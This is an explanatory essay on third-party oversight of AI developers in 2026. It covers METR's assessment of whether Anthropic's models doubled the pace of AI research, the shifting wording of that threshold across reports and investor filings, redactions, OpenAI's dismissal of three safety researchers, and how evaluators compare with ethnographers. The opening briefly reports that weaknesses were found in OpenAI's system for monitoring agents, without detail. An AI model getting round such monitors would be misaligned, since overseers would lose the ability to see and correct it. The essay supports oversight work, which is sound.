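METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring agents, and found weaknesses too. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this.

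### A threshold at twice the speed

METR's longest assessment concerned Anthropic's claim, made since at least February 2026, that the risks from AI speeding up its own research were low. The company's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this, which SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Faster progress could leave people less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour, though it isn't harmful in itself.

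In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February version of the claim and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, for reasons including the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August, covering events up to 15 July. By then it was less confident that it was below the threshold. It also sent METR a private version of the report, and METR examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, roughly nine times the work of the March assessment. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026),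 in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models or receive access to them.

METR published two documents on 5 November 2026. In one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace. The main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

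The second document was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### Eight wordings of one claim

Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so its investor filings also had to describe the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of these filings with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The table also includes the August report, METR's two documents and a news summary by AP (2026).

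| Date in 2026 | Document | Wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, public version | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Progress up to 15 July |
| August | Risk report, private version | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" | Progress up to 15 July |
| 5 November | METR's review | "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold | Progress up to 15 July |
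| 5 November | METR's assessment | Likely about twice the earlier rate | Well-specified tasks, as of October |
| 5 November | AP's summary | "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago" | Anthropic's development of AI in general |
| By 8 November | Amended prospectus | "may imminently meet" the threshold | The near future |
| 9 November | System card | Not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" | One model, Claude Mythos 5.2 |
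| 10 November | Second amendment | Met, "based on what we expect from future models" | Expected progress, along with the overall rate so far |

The two August versions differ most in what they lead a reader to expect. Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator pointed to a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

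That criticism seems fair. If an estimate of 1.97 had a 95% margin of error of ±0.3, the chance that the true factor was above two would be about 42%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower this chance, but a company that thinks it has plausibly crossed a line gives a misleading impression by writing only that it hasn't crossed it yet. The public report did say that Anthropic had become less confident, which is a qualifier, though a vague one.

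The threshold is also less exact than a factor of two sounds. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, with hiring and other causes making up the rest. If only AI's contribution counts towards the threshold, the relevant figure is:

AI's factor = 1 + 0.8 × (overall factor − 1)

If the overall factor is 2, AI's own factor is only 1.8. The overall factor would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace. METR would not have been surprised by an overall factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which corresponds to an AI factor of 1.24 to 2.6. Two people could therefore accept all of METR's numbers and still disagree about whether Anthropic had met its threshold.

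The AP summary leaves out "well-specified tasks", which matters because benchmarks consist of tasks with gradable answers. A model can improve quickly at these without improving as fast at deciding which experiment to run next. In informal polls, staff gave an even higher figure for a different measure, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week may still have to wait for the computers to run it.

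Zinner points out that the system card and the second amendment can both be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the company's direction. According to the filing, the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. So the claim went from "not met" to "met" between 9 and 10 November mainly because its subject changed from the model to the company's direction. The purpose of the documents may also have played a part, because a company that sells shares can get into legal trouble for playing down a risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer the stronger statement. METR's criticism may have influenced the decision too, but the five-day gap between the criticism and the decision is weak evidence of that.

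In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz predicted that a laboratory whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic had already reworded its thresholds, but in November it announced that it had met this one, which counts somewhat against the prediction. A harder test of the prediction is whether the announcement changes how the company develops its models.

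### What the redactions leave readers to trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

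Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible reason for a company worried about an AI race, and it also suits Anthropic commercially. METR reported the reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

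Companies don't always use their power to redact. Anthropic could have vetoed an October review of another part of the August report. In that report, the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That review used only the company's internal report, so there was less to hide. In the spring, four companies had taken part in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which notes hardly any important redactions. The November assessment was about how to build better models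 faster, which is probably the subject a developer most wants to keep secret.

Readers of the November assessment need to consider METR's independence as well as its evidence. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

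Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access as a substitute for publishing, with evaluators seeing what the public can't and sharing "evidence and reasoned conclusions". In this case, the public received most of the conclusions but little of the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature because companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify and no settled methods exist for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. The factor of two is more precise than most safety claims, but the evaluators still disagreed about the answer, and readers can't tell what they disagreed about without seeing the evidence.

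A second evaluator could examine the same confidential material and write down an estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates were 1.3 and 2.5, readers would learn how much the estimates depend on judgement without learning any trade secrets. Anthropic could also agree to release the redacted evidence after a fixed period, when it would be less useful to competitors.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

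Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (AP, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

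Korbak said that talking to METR was the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone allowed to talk to an evaluator might still send something that company policy prohibited. To judge this, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy and the instructions Korbak had received.

The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. This effect has not been measured, but there are reasons to take the fear seriously whichever side is right. Colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell what is safe to say, so they may tell an evaluator only what is already in the documents. Charnock and colleagues expect staff to tell on-site evaluators about concerns they haven't raised with management, but evaluators would largely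 lose this advantage if staff held back.

If ten employees know about a fault and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, the evaluator has about an 89% chance of hearing about it. If caution cuts each employee's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 40%. Employees talk to each other and worry about the same events, so the fall could be steeper.

OpenAI also has an interest in enforcing its rules, because a company that couldn't protect confidential information would be less likely to let evaluators in. A company and an evaluator could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before an assessment begins, that any employee may answer any question within its scope. The evaluator would then be responsible for keeping the answers confidential. Evaluators could also publish how many employees approached them unprompted each quarter. A sharp drop after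 a dismissal would suggest, but not prove, that people were afraid.

### Evaluators and ethnographers compared

Embedded evaluators have gained the kind of access that ethnographers of AI have wanted for years, but the evaluators use it to answer a different question.

| | Embedded evaluators | Ethnographers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the risk, and do the safeguards work? | How do colleagues come to accept a result as good enough? |
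| Time | Six days to eleven weeks in 2026 | Twelve weeks with the InstructAI team, six months at DeepNetwork, two years at the Salk Institute |
| Independence | No payment from Anthropic, but free tokens and a need for future access | Sometimes a job at the company studied, or a confidentiality agreement with it |
| Protection of informants | Weaker if the company arranges the interviews and so knows who gave them | Usually anonymity, often for the company as well |
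| Control of publication | METR controlled its conclusions, while Anthropic could redact the evidence | Varies from full control to a company taking back the data |

METR's staff put in about 1,100 hours, the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks, while Szymanski spent 70.8 hours observing the InstructAI team. The difference is smaller than it looks because METR's staff spent much of their time on data, and an evaluator can work in an office for months without attending the meeting where somebody decides how to word a result.

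Informants may be safer talking to ethnographers than to evaluators, because ethnographers can disguise the company as well as the person. Evaluators have to name the company because the public wants to know about its models. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint a liaison to coordinate an assessment. This would save time, but a liaison who books every interview knows who talked. Evaluators could ask for a staff list and choose whom to approach themselves, or interview more people than they need so that no remark points to one person.

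METR was better placed than any academic has been to study how a company words a safety claim. It had the public and private versions of the August report and could interview people at the company. An ethnographer there would have asked who wrote "not yet by a factor of 2", whether earlier drafts included the sentence about plausibly exceeding that factor, and who decided to leave that sentence out. The answers would help an evaluator judge the next report, because removing a sentence to protect a trade secret calls for a different remedy than removing it because it looked bad.

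Ethnographers also know that people may behave differently when someone is watching. Staff who know when an evaluator is coming can tidy up their records beforehand. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as one option. A long stay can also help, because people find it hard to keep up changed behavior for months.

Ethnographers, in turn, could adopt METR's redaction statement. When a company took back the data from one of Scheuerman's projects, outsiders could not tell how far the published findings depended on it. An academic who has to accept company review could at least negotiate the right to disclose what kinds of material the company removed and whether the conclusions relied on them. Ethnographers could also say how wrong they might be, as METR does. Even a rough estimate that a team changed its scoring rules after seeing the answers in "between a tenth and a third of its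 tests" would be more useful than "often".

An evaluation team of five could include one ethnographer, who would follow a single claim from the first test to the published sentence while the others measured the risk. Companies may resist, because a study of how they word their claims is more likely to embarrass them than to reveal anything useful to a competitor. A rule that allowed redactions only for sensitive information would give them little ground for removing embarrassing findings.
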